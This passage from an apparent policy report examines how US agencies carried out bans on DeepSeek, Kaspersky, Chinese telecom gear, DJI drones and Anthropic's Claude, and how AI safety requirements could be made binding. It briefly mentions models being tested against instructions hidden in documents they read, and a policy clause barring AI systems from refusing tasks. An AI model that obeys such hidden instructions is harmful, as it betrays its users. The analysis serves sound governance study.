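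It is also unclear how many of these people broke a rule. The Navy prohibited DeepSeek around this time and said it already had guidance against using open-source AI for official work. The Air Force had no policy on DeepSeek, though it restricted what staff could put into commercial AI systems. The Army had discouraged its commands from banning generative AI outright. An employee who tried the chatbot on Monday may have been careless without violating a ban. In February, senators asked the Pentagon how many employees had connected to DeepSeek and whether it had deleted the app from all its devices, according to Senator Budd's office (2025).

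Civilian agencies reported little staff interest in DeepSeek. FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened* found that the Department of Agriculture recorded one attempt to reach DeepSeek in the months after January 2025. The department did not say whether anyone had tried before its block began on 28 January, and several other agencies did not respond. Logs like these also don't record what staff do on their own phones.

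### How common it is

In 2025, the inspector general recommended that the Pentagon find out how many of its staff used outside messaging services for official business. The office of the under secretary for intelligence replied that it could not, partly because of privacy concerns and its limited authority. It offered instead to do a smaller risk assessment and to add two questions, about what supervisors knew and had done, to a survey of Pentagon components planned for 2027. The inspector general considered this inadequate and too late.

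There are ways to estimate how many staff use a forbidden tool while protecting their privacy. For example, each person can toss a coin in private, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" then doesn't reveal whether that person uses the tool. If 60% of a large group say yes, about 50 percentage points come from heads. The other 10 points come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of staff use the tool.

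The department kept a strict rule but declined to check how many people followed it, which is closer to decoupling than anything in the removal of Claude. This evidence is not conclusive, because officials had also repeated the rule many times and agreed to provide better tools. But 22 of the 48 recommendations in the seven earlier reports were still open in September 2025.

No public survey appears to cover unapproved AI use among American defence or intelligence staff. The most recent survey of public employees covers Scotland. O'Sullivan (2026) reports in *Using it, not trusting it* that AI was in everyday use among 130 public sector workers, who rated their trust in it at 4.5 out of 10 on average and described rules full of grey areas. Even with a random sample of that size, a percentage could be wrong by about nine points in either direction. The survey is better evidence that staff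 are unsure of the rules than of how often they break them.

Surveys of British workers in general give very different answers.

- In a Deloitte survey, nearly 10% admitted turning to AI tools that their employer "has banned or would disapprove of", as Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports.
- 71% had used AI tools that their employer had not approved. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cited this figure in September 2026, and Heaton (2026), in *Your policy is why they went around you*, traces it to research by Microsoft.

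Much of the gap probably comes from the wording. A worker whose employer has never mentioned AI is using an unapproved tool, but the employer may not object to it. Microsoft also sells approved AI tools to employers, so it benefits from a high figure. Deloitte's wording is closer to describing a broken ban, which some people will not admit to even in a survey. *Workers are so keen on using AI at work* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that many of those surveyed kept their AI use quiet because they worried that managers would think AI could do their jobs. Neither figure transfers easily to an organisation where staff can lose their security clearances.

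### Blocking, logging and discipline

An agency can quickly block a tool on computers it controls, though the first attempt rarely works fully. The Department of Transportation blocked DeepSeek on 30 January 2025 but at first had trouble finding all of its web addresses. The Department of Energy went further and prohibited DeepSeek on any personal device that staff used to reach its network, with exceptions for research at national laboratories. Such a rule is hard to enforce on personal phones.

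Logging can show an agency what happened, but often too late to prevent it. CISA's systems raised alerts about Gottumukkala's uploads, but by then the documents were already on another company's servers. Software that inspects files before they leave the agency would help more. Neither would have caught Hegseth's messages, because he sent them from his own phone.

There is little public evidence on whether discipline deters anyone. The inspector general's report on Hegseth made one recommendation, about how Central Command marks classified documents, and left the broader problem to a companion report that called for better training of senior officials. In the Defense Digital Service case, the inspector general asked the Secretary to take "appropriate action" and later closed the recommendation without saying in its summary what the action was. Heavy penalties could also discourage employees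 from reporting mistakes in time to contain them.

### Whether approved tools replace unapproved ones

A former official told FedScoop that giving federal staff something better than DeepSeek mattered more than formally banning it. The Pentagon has tried to provide an alternative at very large scale with GenAI.mil, which it opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. DefenseScoop reported that the launch came without comprehensive guides or formal training, and that some users were worried about privacy. The U.S. Marine Corps later told Marines, in *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance*, that they were responsible for checking whatever the tools produced.

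GenAI.mil had 1.1 million users after about two months, according to DefenseScoop. By September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform, about half a million of them nearly every day, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*. Harper also reports that James Mazol, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering, told a conference that roughly 80,000 people in the department had been using generative AI at the start of Trump's second term. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher number from the same month. The two officials may have counted differently, or the 1.7 million may have been out of date, since the Pentagon had already used that figure in August.

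These numbers do not show that unapproved use fell. The platform gained about 1.6 million users, but the earlier figure of 80,000 presumably leaves out most people who were using chatbots without permission, so we don't know how many of the new users were already doing so. If the Deloitte rate applied to the Pentagon, about 300,000 of its staff would have used unapproved tools. Even if all of them had switched to GenAI.mil, at least 1.3 million of its new users would not have used unapproved tools before. If Microsoft's 71% applied, about 2.1 million staff would have used unapproved tools, and every new GenAI.mil user could have been one of them. The Deloitte rate seems more realistic for a military organisation, which suggests that GenAI.mil mostly added to total use, though it may also have reduced unapproved use.

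Someone who learns to work with AI on an approved platform may look for a better model elsewhere. The Pentagon announced on 9 February that it was adding ChatGPT, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. ChatGPT arrived on 31 August, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes as months of security testing. For more than six months, anyone who preferred ChatGPT could use the public version immediately or wait for the approved one. The testing was sensible, but a long wait makes the unapproved product more attractive.

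In June 2026, six months after GenAI.mil opened, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency warned that unauthorised AI tools could leak data, according to NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok*. This suggests officials did not think the platform had solved the problem, though the warning does not show how many people were using such tools. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to assess the security risks of authorised and unauthorised AI software.

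The Pentagon could use records it probably already has to count weekly attempts to reach commercial chatbots from its networks before and after each service adopted GenAI.mil. The Coast Guard, which had not adopted the platform by February, would be a rough comparison, although it belongs to Homeland Security and follows different rules. A fall in attempts would be encouraging, but it could also mean that staff had moved to their phones, so the Pentagon would also need an anonymous survey.

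Harper lists only Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, but some Pentagon workers told Reuters in March that they thought Claude was better. Those workers have more reason than most to open a personal Claude account. Nobody has published evidence of how many did, so the Pentagon's statement in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products can only describe the systems it controls.

It may also become harder to keep the approved tools good enough that staff choose to use them. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September that the spread of AI into everything "scares me", mainly because the department lacks the computing capacity. He wants staff to use models no larger than their tasks require. That would save money, but if the approved models become noticeably slower or weaker than those on their phones, more staff will have a reason to use unapproved ones.

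## When bans on suppliers have worked

The Pentagon can vouch only for the systems it controls, but the government has removed banned products from such systems before. Since 2017 it has banned Russian antivirus software, Chinese telecommunications equipment and cameras, and Chinese drones. Many civilian agencies also stopped using Claude for about a month in 2026.

A ban may stop new purchases but leave old equipment running, or remove equipment from an agency's own offices but not what its contractors have installed. Public evidence mostly covers purchases and removals. Agencies rarely publish anything that would show whether a ban made them safer.

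### Kaspersky antivirus software

Antivirus software can read almost every file on a computer and takes regular updates from its maker, so a hostile government with influence over the maker could do a lot of damage. US officials worried about ties between Moscow-based Kaspersky Lab and Russian intelligence. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Cyber Alert* (2017), the General Services Administration removed Kaspersky from its list of approved vendors on 11 July 2017. On 13 September, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop using the company's products.

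The order was a binding operational directive, which agencies must follow by law (Department of Homeland Security, 2017). SecurityWeek reported that agencies had 30 days to find Kaspersky products, another 30 to plan their removal and another 30 to start removing them. Unlike President Trump's post about Claude, the directive required agencies to take an inventory first.

In November 2017, Jeanette Manfra, a senior Homeland Security official, told Congress that 94% of agencies had reported back and that about 15% of those had found Kaspersky software. Most agencies therefore complied by searching and finding nothing. When Kaspersky sued, it valued its active federal licences at less than $54,000. Congress added a statutory ban that took effect in October 2018, and the D.C. Circuit rejected the company's legal challenge that November.

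CISA's *BOD 17-01*, the web version of the directive, includes exceptions. One covered Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, so an agency could comply fully and still have that code running on a network device. In 2024 the Commerce Department barred Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to anyone in the United States, without exceptions. The 2017 directive is a good model of how to organise a removal, but that removal was easy because agencies used little of the software and had many competing products to choose from.

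### Huawei, ZTE and Chinese cameras

Section 889 of the 2019 defence authorisation act had a much larger target, covering telecommunications and video equipment from five Chinese companies: Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. According to the law firm PilieroMazza, Part A prohibits the government from buying products or services in which a substantial or essential component comes from these companies. Part B, which took effect on 13 August 2020, prohibits contracts with firms that use the equipment, even for work unrelated to the government. A contractor with a Hikvision camera at an overseas warehouse could lose its federal business.

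The Pentagon needed more time to apply Part B to its contractors. Defense One's *Pentagon Extends Deadline for Contractors' Ban on Chinese Equipment* (2020) reports that the Director of National Intelligence, John Ratcliffe, granted it a waiver of about seven weeks, until 30 September 2020, for goods unlikely to pose an immediate threat. The Pentagon's acquisition chief, Ellen Lord, said it would not seek further waivers at that time. Inside Defense later reported that the waiver, still limited to "low-risk, high-volume items", had been extended to 30 September 2022, for a total of more than two years.

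The extension was long, but it was less of a loophole because its scope and end date were published and an official outside the Pentagon had approved it. Kirsten Davies, by contrast, could approve exemptions from her own removal order for Claude, and the public would not necessarily learn of them. The Pentagon told Inside Defense that it was not seeking waivers for other kinds of purchases, and Part B took full effect for its contracts on 1 October 2022.

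Enforcement depends largely on what contractors report about themselves. Mayer Brown (2022) warned that a contractor could face a false claims case for inaccurate statements, and the government advised firms in its interim rule to set up a process for checking. Fear of a fraud case gives firms good reason to check carefully, but some will still not recognise a banned component sold under another name.

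Government buyers had the same difficulty. In December 2021, TechCrunch and the trade publication IPVM reported that at least three agencies, including the Army, had bought surveillance equipment from Lorex, a brand that Dahua then owned. A buyer who knew only the five names in the law could have missed the connection. The inspector general's 2019 audit had found no purchases of banned cameras after Congress acted, but its spending figures ended in September 2018, less than two months after the ban. These findings suggest that banning suppliers by name quickly stops the obvious purchases but is less effective against subsidiaries and rebranded goods.

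In one case, under a separate law, Congress gave small telephone companies $1.9 billion to replace the Huawei and ZTE equipment they had to remove from their networks, but the approved claims came to nearly $5 billion. Many companies said they could not finish the work with what they received, and Congress added about $3 billion in December 2024. The companies could not switch off the old equipment while they waited, because their customers would have lost service.

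### DJI drones

The Chinese company DJI makes most of the small drones flown in the United States, and for years its American competitors offered little at a similar price. In August 2017 the US Army told units to stop flying DJI drones, uninstall the company's apps and remove the batteries. In 2018 the Pentagon suspended the purchase and use of all commercial drones but allowed exemptions. Voice of America reported in 2019 that the Air Force and Navy had since bought DJI drones under these exemptions.

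In December 2019 Congress prohibited the Pentagon from buying or operating drones made in China. It exempted uses including training, testing and intelligence work, and let the Secretary of Defense waive the ban in individual cases by certifying to Congress that the purchase was in the national interest. Some of these exemptions are necessary for security, since soldiers who have to shoot down DJI drones need some to practise on. The Pentagon also tried to create substitutes, and in 2020 it published a short list of approved models from other makers.

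Civilian agencies found the change harder. In January 2020, the Interior Department grounded its fleet of about 800 drones, nearly all of which came from China or contained Chinese parts. The stated worry was that the drones might send data to China, but the department still allowed flights for emergencies such as wildfires and search and rescue, where losing the drones would have been most dangerous. The Pentagon kept Claude during the war with Iran for a similar reason, but its exception covered the whole system until a deadline rather than a defined set of emergencies.

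A statute passed in December 2023 extended the ban to civilian agencies for five years. It stopped purchases at once but let agencies fly drones they already had until 22 December 2025, with exemptions for wildfire work, search and rescue, and several kinds of security and research work. Also on 22 December 2025, the Federal Communications Commission added foreign-made drones to its list of equipment that threatens national security, which keeps new models off the American market. Existing DJI models remained legal to sell and fly privately. In January 2026, the commission exempted Pentagon-cleared drones for one year.

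Civilian agencies had to stop most flights eight years after the Army's order. The delay was partly deliberate, since Congress gave them two years to find replacements. The ban has so many exemptions that a federal employee flying a DJI drone in 2026 may be acting lawfully, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge compliance.

### The civilian agencies and Claude

The fastest of the four bans had the weakest legal basis, a post by President Trump on 27 February. Thirteen of the civilian agencies Anthropic sued took steps to comply, according to the summary judgment order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Lin found that eight had issued final orders, but the record did not show that the other five had finished deciding. Four more defendants, including the Social Security Administration and the Federal Reserve Board, took no part.

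Most of the information on what the agencies used Claude for comes from FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*, which drew on the agencies' public lists of AI uses and statements from their staff.

| Agency | Recorded step | Known use of Claude | Final order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Services Administration | Suspended Anthropic's models on its USAi platform, 27 February | Offered to other agencies | Yes |
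| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access, 27 February | Summaries and drafting, in a trial phase | Yes |
| Federal Housing Finance Agency | Director announced an end to all use | Not listed | Yes |
| State | Told staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP" | One of several models in its internal chatbot | Yes |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to authorise Claude, 28 February | Request pending | Yes |
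| Treasury | Announced an end to use, 2 March | Coding by about 100 engineers | Yes |
| Energy | Its nuclear security arm paused funded work that used Claude | Work at national laboratories | Yes |
| Homeland Security | Ordered firewall blocks | Not detailed | Yes |
| Health and Human Services | Disabled staff accounts | Available to all staff | Not shown |
| Veterans Affairs | Suspended access on 3 March until further guidance | Reviewing possible cyberattacks | Not shown |
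| Securities and Exchange Commission | Told staff to remove Claude from a website | Not listed | Not shown |
| Commerce | Several offices removed Anthropic's products, early March | Trade reports and charts, planned | Not shown |
| NASA | Ended at least some access | Two chatbots, one of them planned | Not shown |

These 13 agencies can't be used to estimate the rate of compliance, because Anthropic had little reason to sue agencies that had done nothing. On 18 March, The Hill (2026) reported that unnamed agencies were still reviewing their use of Claude and might have it available. Nearly three weeks after the order, several had received no formal guidance beyond the President's post.

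The speed of removal also depends on what counts as removal. Health and Human Services (HHS) disabled its staff's Claude accounts within hours. It then told its divisions' technology chiefs to find out which other systems used Anthropic's models and identify alternatives, but not to change anything yet. Software that had Claude built in posed the same difficulties as in Maven, but the injunction came within a month, before most agencies had to deal with them.

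### Who got Claude back

After the injunction of 26 March, GSA said that it would again offer Anthropic's models on its purchasing schedule and in its own staff chatbot. According to a status report that the government filed on 6 April, agencies had rescinded their earlier guidance, restored access to Anthropic's products and told contractors to reinstate its services (summarised in Mayrell, 2026, *Anthropic Blacklisting Blocked, For Now*). The same day, *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction* (Swift, 2026) described notices telling federal staff that their accounts worked again.

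The Pentagon circulated a memorandum about the injunction on 2 April but said it would "continue to transition from Anthropic to other AI providers", according to MLex's *US says it's in compliance with injunction blocking Anthropic risk designation* (2026). The injunction allowed the Pentagon to change providers.

The government's report is good evidence that civilian agencies lifted their blocks, since officials certified it to a judge who could punish them for a false statement. In August, Lin observed that the agencies had complied for more than five months. But agencies that were allowed to use Claude again did not necessarily do so. Treasury's engineers had already moved to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, and nothing published shows whether they went back. Claude's removal is less well documented than its return, because the civilian agencies did not have to report to anyone on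 how thoroughly they had removed it.

FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) reported on 20 October that HHS planned to buy from Anthropic without competition. The department wanted to keep Claude running after 31 October, when the one-dollar offer to agencies ended, according to Bruce's *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic* (2026). A week later, GSA widened its agreement with Anthropic to give agencies 40% off usage charges with no minimum purchase, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026).

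### Whether the ban worked only where Claude mattered least

Four agencies gave up little by complying, so they had low switching costs under the decision rule. The Office of Personnel Management said it was still in the "initial steps" of using Claude and that stopping should not affect its work. A Treasury spokesman said that moving about 100 engineers to other tools had "proceeded easily". The State Department had built its internal chatbot to run on several models, so it could drop one and keep the service. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's first recorded step was to turn down a model it had not yet approved. Kaspersky's small federal sales are also consistent with low switching costs.

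NASA looks like the opposite case. It was unclear whether its two chatbots could fall back on another model, and its Jet Propulsion Laboratory had used Claude to help plan a drive on Mars, as Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) noted. NASA told FedScoop that it would meet the "six-month phase out requirement", so it evidently counted itself among the unnamed agencies to which the President had given six months. NASA had more to lose and read the same post more generously, but it also ended some access immediately, so the contrast is not sharp.

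HHS is the best evidence that heavy users also complied quickly. It had given Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025, and thousands of employees had a few hours to save their work. An agency leader told The Hill that people lost chats and code, with "no spin-down time", and called it a waste of government resources. HHS may not have intended these losses, since it had promised in an internal email, seen by FedScoop, to preserve users' history. It shut Claude off despite the substantial disruption, which suggests that it expected the penalty for defying a public order from the President to be worse.

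Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting* reports that department staff could still use ChatGPT and Gemini as substitutes, but that losing Claude might slow the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) efforts to speed up drug reviews. According to the court record, one of Anthropic's partners, with a multimillion-dollar annual contract, had already moved its FDA work to a competing model. The October purchase suggests that HHS still saw an advantage in Claude, though it may only have wanted to avoid another interruption before the wider competition.

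Low dependence therefore explains only some of the speed. HHS staff depended on Claude more than the Office of Personnel Management did, but less than planners who were using it in a war. No civilian agency on the list is known to have switched off a system whose failure that week would have killed people. How an agency that relied on such a system would have responded to the same order is unknown.

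### What agencies know about their suppliers

An agency can't remove a product from inside its other products unless it knows the product is there. Treasury's public list of AI uses did not mention Claude, although the department's engineers were using it to write code. FedScoop found that about half of the lists from 20 agencies mentioned Claude or Anthropic, and considered that an undercount. An agency that buys a tool from Palantir or Amazon may not record which company's model the tool runs.

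The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had found the underlying weakness years earlier. In *Information Technology* (2020), GAO checked 23 civilian agencies for seven basic practices for managing supply chain risk, such as putting an executive in charge, documenting the agency's suppliers, and reviewing a potential supplier before buying. None of the agencies had all seven practices fully in place, and 14 had none. Six agencies had the most common practice, and at most three had each of the others.

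GAO made 145 recommendations. If it made one for each missing practice, the agencies had 16 of a possible 161 in place, or about 10%. When explaining the gaps, agencies most often said they were waiting for guidance, in several cases from the Federal Acquisition Security Council. GAO answered that they already had guidance from 2015, and that the White House budget office had required them to manage these risks since 2016.

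Early progress was slow. By May 2021 GAO had updates from only six of the 23 agencies, and HSToday reports that none had fully carried out its recommendations. The Pentagon, which GAO examined separately, did better. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the department had fully adopted four of the seven practices and partly adopted three, including the review of potential suppliers. According to GAO, it completed one of those three, a department-wide strategy, in July 2024.

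The most recent follow-up concerns a related problem, the Pentagon's ability to identify its suppliers' own suppliers. GAO had recommended that one organisation lead that work, and the Pentagon had agreed and proposed a unit for the job, but GAO still listed the recommendation as open in January 2026. Two months later, the Pentagon told its components to find and remove Anthropic's products throughout their systems and contracts.

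GAO counted procedures, but an agency with no strategy can still uninstall a program when told to. The counts are more useful for predicting which part of a ban will be slow. An agency with poor records of what its products contain should be able to stop buying a named product quickly but take much longer to find it inside other products. This is roughly what happened with Lorex cameras and with contractors' use of Claude.

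### Comparing the bans

| Feature | Kaspersky | Section 889 | DJI | Claude at civilian agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Branded products; code inside other products left out | Named companies, including contractors' own use | Drones made in China, under the 2019 law | All use; unclear for systems with Claude inside |
| Legal force | Binding directive, then a statute | Statute | Orders, then statutes | Presidential post that cited no statute |
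| Substitutes | Many | Many, often dearer | Few at first | Several chatbots; fewer for built-in uses |
| Technical blocking | Scan for and uninstall software | Block orders by name; remove equipment by hand | Ground each drone | Close accounts and block sites centrally |
| Money for replacement | None in the directive | Only for small telephone companies, under another law | None in the bans themselves | None |
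| Waivers | Exceptions written into the directive | One for the Pentagon, with a limited scope and end date | Standing exemptions and case-by-case waivers | No procedure; six months for some agencies |
| Checks on compliance | Reports to Homeland Security at each stage | Contractors' own statements, with a risk of fraud cases | Certificates to Congress for Pentagon waivers | No reporting system for removal |
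| Reported result | Few agencies had it; those that did had to remove it | Some later purchases under another brand | Lawful purchases and flights continued for years | Fast blocking, reversed after a month |

A ban's legal force seems to be a poor guide to how quickly agencies comply. Some agencies stopped using Claude within a day of a social media post that a court later ruled unlawful, while statutes against DJI took years to have their full effect. Statutes may matter more for keeping a product out once attention has moved elsewhere. The ban on Claude lasted about four weeks at the civilian agencies, too short to test whether officials would have kept enforcing it.

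The availability of substitutes and the ability to block a product centrally fit the results better. Agencies moved fastest where they had another product ready and an administrator could cut off everyone's access at once, and slowly where they had to replace physical equipment or had nothing comparable to buy. The two explanations are hard to separate because they tend to occur together. Chatbots are easy to replace and block, while drones are hard to replace or block. Inside the Pentagon, the Marine Corps avoided Claude while Central Command kept using it under the same order. This suggests that dependence on a product matters, but it is only one comparison.

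Four cases are too few to show which of seven features matters. Suppose each ban either succeeded or failed, and a coin toss decided whether each feature was present in each case. Any one feature would have a 1 in 16 chance of matching all four results, and the chance that at least one of the seven would do so is 1 − (15/16)⁷, or about 36%. A perfect match in this table would therefore be unsurprising even if none of the features affected success. The real results are also less clear-cut, because each ban worked in some respects and not in others.

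The choice of cases adds another bias. These bans are well known because Congress, courts or journalists took an interest in them, and officials may comply more carefully when they expect attention. A ban that drew little notice at a small agency would probably not appear in the public record, whether it failed or succeeded.

A comparison of agencies under a single order would be more informative, since the law, date and product would be the same. The President's post came close to creating these conditions. Researchers could ask each agency how many people used Claude on 26 February, how many systems had Claude built in, what substitutes the agency had, and when each use stopped. If agencies with many built-in uses took longer even when they had good substitutes, the main obstacle was technical. If they stopped as quickly as the other agencies, dependence mattered less than NASA's reading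 of the order suggests. The government's lists of AI uses are too incomplete for this comparison, but the agencies' account records and network logs might be enough.

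## Making safety requirements on frontier models binding

The bans on Kaspersky, Huawei, DJI and Claude all targeted suppliers or their country of origin. A safety requirement on a frontier model would instead set conditions on how agencies test the model and what they use it for, whoever made it. The dispute with Anthropic was not about a requirement of this kind, so the military's use of Claude and Mythos in 2026 did not break one, as far as anyone has reported.

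### A label on a supplier and a requirement on a model

A risk designation covers a company and all its products, and an agency complies by getting rid of them. A safety requirement for a model covers one version of it in one kind of work. For example, a model that reads captured documents might have to ignore instructions hidden in them at least 99% of the time. An agency would comply by testing the model and keeping it away from such documents until it passed. A model can pass or fail whether or not the company that made it is trusted.

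Courts disagree on whether the Anthropic designation punished a supplier for its limits on use or guarded against those limits. The designation was not based on a failed test. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Pentagon's record did not discuss the department's ability to test each Claude model before use, or explain why testing would miss hidden biases. A command that kept using Claude was therefore not ignoring test results, and its conduct is weak evidence of whether it would have ignored them.

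An agency that had to give up a model that failed testing would need to rebuild workflows and retrain staff, as Maven's users did, and would have the same trouble finding copies inside other products. But decoupling is a greater danger for model requirements than it was for the removal of Claude, because compliance with a testing rule is easier to fake. Network logs can show that computers no longer contact a banned model, whereas a signed test report may describe a test that was too easy or a result that nobody acted on.

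Leaders may also have an interest in not enforcing a safety requirement. Hegseth wanted Claude gone, so his office had a reason to press the components to stop using it. But leaders who want a new model quickly have a reason to overlook its test results, as the Pentagon's agreement to use Grok on classified systems suggests. A safety requirement would do little to stop those leaders if they could waive it in private.

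### The rules in late 2026

| Instrument | Main content | Reach over security agencies | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget office memoranda M-25-21 and M-25-22, April 2025 | Testing and oversight of high-impact AI; terms for buying AI | Leave out national security systems | Apply to other federal systems |
| National Security Memorandum 25, October 2024 | Forbidden uses and minimum safeguards | Covered them | Trump rescinded it on 5 June 2026 |
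| National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, June 2026 | Faster adoption, testing, no supplier shut-off | Covers them | Details were due in September and October |
| "Any lawful use" instruction, January 2026 | No supplier limits beyond the law | Covers the Pentagon | Deadline passed on 8 July |
| Directive 3000.09 | Human judgment and reviews for autonomous weapons | Covers the Pentagon's weapons | New version due by 3 September |
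| Defence authorisation bill for 2027 | Limits on military AI, incident records | Would cover the Pentagon | No final text by mid-October |
| Tests by the Commerce Department's AI centre | Evaluation before release | None | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | Duties on developers and users | Leaves out purely military and national security use | Exclusion in the Act since 2024 |

The budget office's memoranda come closest to a general safety rule. Under M-25-21, an AI use is high-impact if its output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The agency must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it and train the people who oversee it. An agency that cannot do this must stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer signs a waiver. The officer must explain in writing why compliance would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede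 critical operations, review the waiver every year and report it to the budget office. This procedure is sensible, but it does not apply to national security systems. The memoranda could therefore require the Pentagon to do more testing on software that screens job applicants than on software that ranks targets.

Security agencies had their own counterpart until June 2026. The framework issued with President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 prohibited some uses and set out concrete steps to protect rights and liberties, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*. President Trump rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance", then less than 20 months old, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the old memorandum outdated and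 said it had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates".

Specialists disagree about how much changed. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that most of the new memorandum works against civil liberties. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum and the June executive order on AI security as a turn towards caution. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the earlier policies, told Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change".

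The memorandum supports each of them on a different point. It requires "rigorous" testing of AI across the national security agencies, but on privacy it requires little more than compliance with existing law. Trump left the details to later documents. A policy on AI in national security systems, similar to M-25-21 where appropriate, was due by 3 September, and the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence had until 3 October to submit standard test methods. It is unclear whether either deadline was met, and some of the resulting documents may be classified.

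Trump was specific about suppliers, by contrast. Agencies must end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, a requirement that Nguyen and Horowitz connect with the Anthropic dispute in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. An agency head can make an exception for up to a year, but must personally report it in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum has no such procedure for keeping a model that fails a test. Reliability is among the policies, so a company that kept delivering unreliable models could in principle lose its contracts too, but outsiders could not force an agency to end them, because the memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

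The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is older and more detailed. The current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials review covered weapons before development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary can waive these reviews for an urgent military need. Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to issue a new version. That version was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued that people routinely confuse the directive's categories.

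Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that quickly revising the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy might compress testing or weaken human judgment. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had, because the Pentagon has said little about how it applies the policy's reviews to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Legislators have tried to at least make exceptions to the policy visible. One section, reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, would make notice of waivers a federal legal requirement.

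The directive is also a poor fit for the military's use of Claude, because a model that summarises reports and helps a planner choose targets does not itself select and attack anything. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would extend the limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own version on 10 June. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes fairly demanding conditions. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system would record the data and logic behind each target. The Pentagon would also collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The office that would test whether systems work in realistic conditions is a weak point,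 because the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

The bill would also bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and from monitoring, tracking or profiling individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The second ban resembles the surveillance limit that Anthropic refused to drop. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) notes that the full House had passed its version by 15 October, but the Senate's was still a committee text.

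The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers, but it cannot stop an agency from using a model that does badly. The EU AI Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European intelligence service can use a system that would need extensive checks in a hospital. The Act does apply if police use the same system for ordinary law enforcement.

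### "Any lawful use" and the limits of usage policies

In his January instruction, Hegseth also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Jessica Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, interprets this as covering safeguards inside a model as well as contract terms. Hegseth accepted the danger that models might not behave as their makers and users intend, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The General Services Administration then drafted a clause for civilian purchases that would stop AI systems from refusing a task because of the supplier's policies.

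An "any lawful use" clause does not cancel a required test. The Pentagon could buy a model without supplier limits and still keep it out of targeting until it was reliable enough. But the clause makes a great deal depend on the law, which barely covers some questions. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* argues that only Pentagon policy, chiefly Directive 3000.09, specifically regulates autonomous weapons. The Secretary can rewrite that policy.

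OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, as quoted in In re Arkansas' *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, says the model will not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If a new directive required human control less often, the clause might prohibit less. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", but Tillipman notes that outsiders can't check how that works without the full text. A later amendment says the system will not be "intentionally" used for domestic surveillance. She warns that this wording may not cover information about Americans that the system turns up while doing something else.

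Anthropic wanted explicit prohibitions but had no better means of enforcing them, since its usage policy was what the district court called "a purely contractual limit". Claude Gov recorded a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the safeguard could not intervene. An analyst could have broken the surveillance limit repeatedly without the company finding out, unless somebody told it. Apart from any refusals Anthropic had trained into the model, the limits that the two sides fought over for months depended on the Pentagon's willingness to observe them.

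A supplier that discovers a breach has weak remedies. Tillipman explains that it can usually only claim money afterwards under ordinary federal contracts, and that it has only the remedies it negotiated under an other transaction agreement. It may be able to terminate the agreement, but by then the misuse has happened, and the government may refuse to give up the system. Officials told The Washington Post that they would use government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready.

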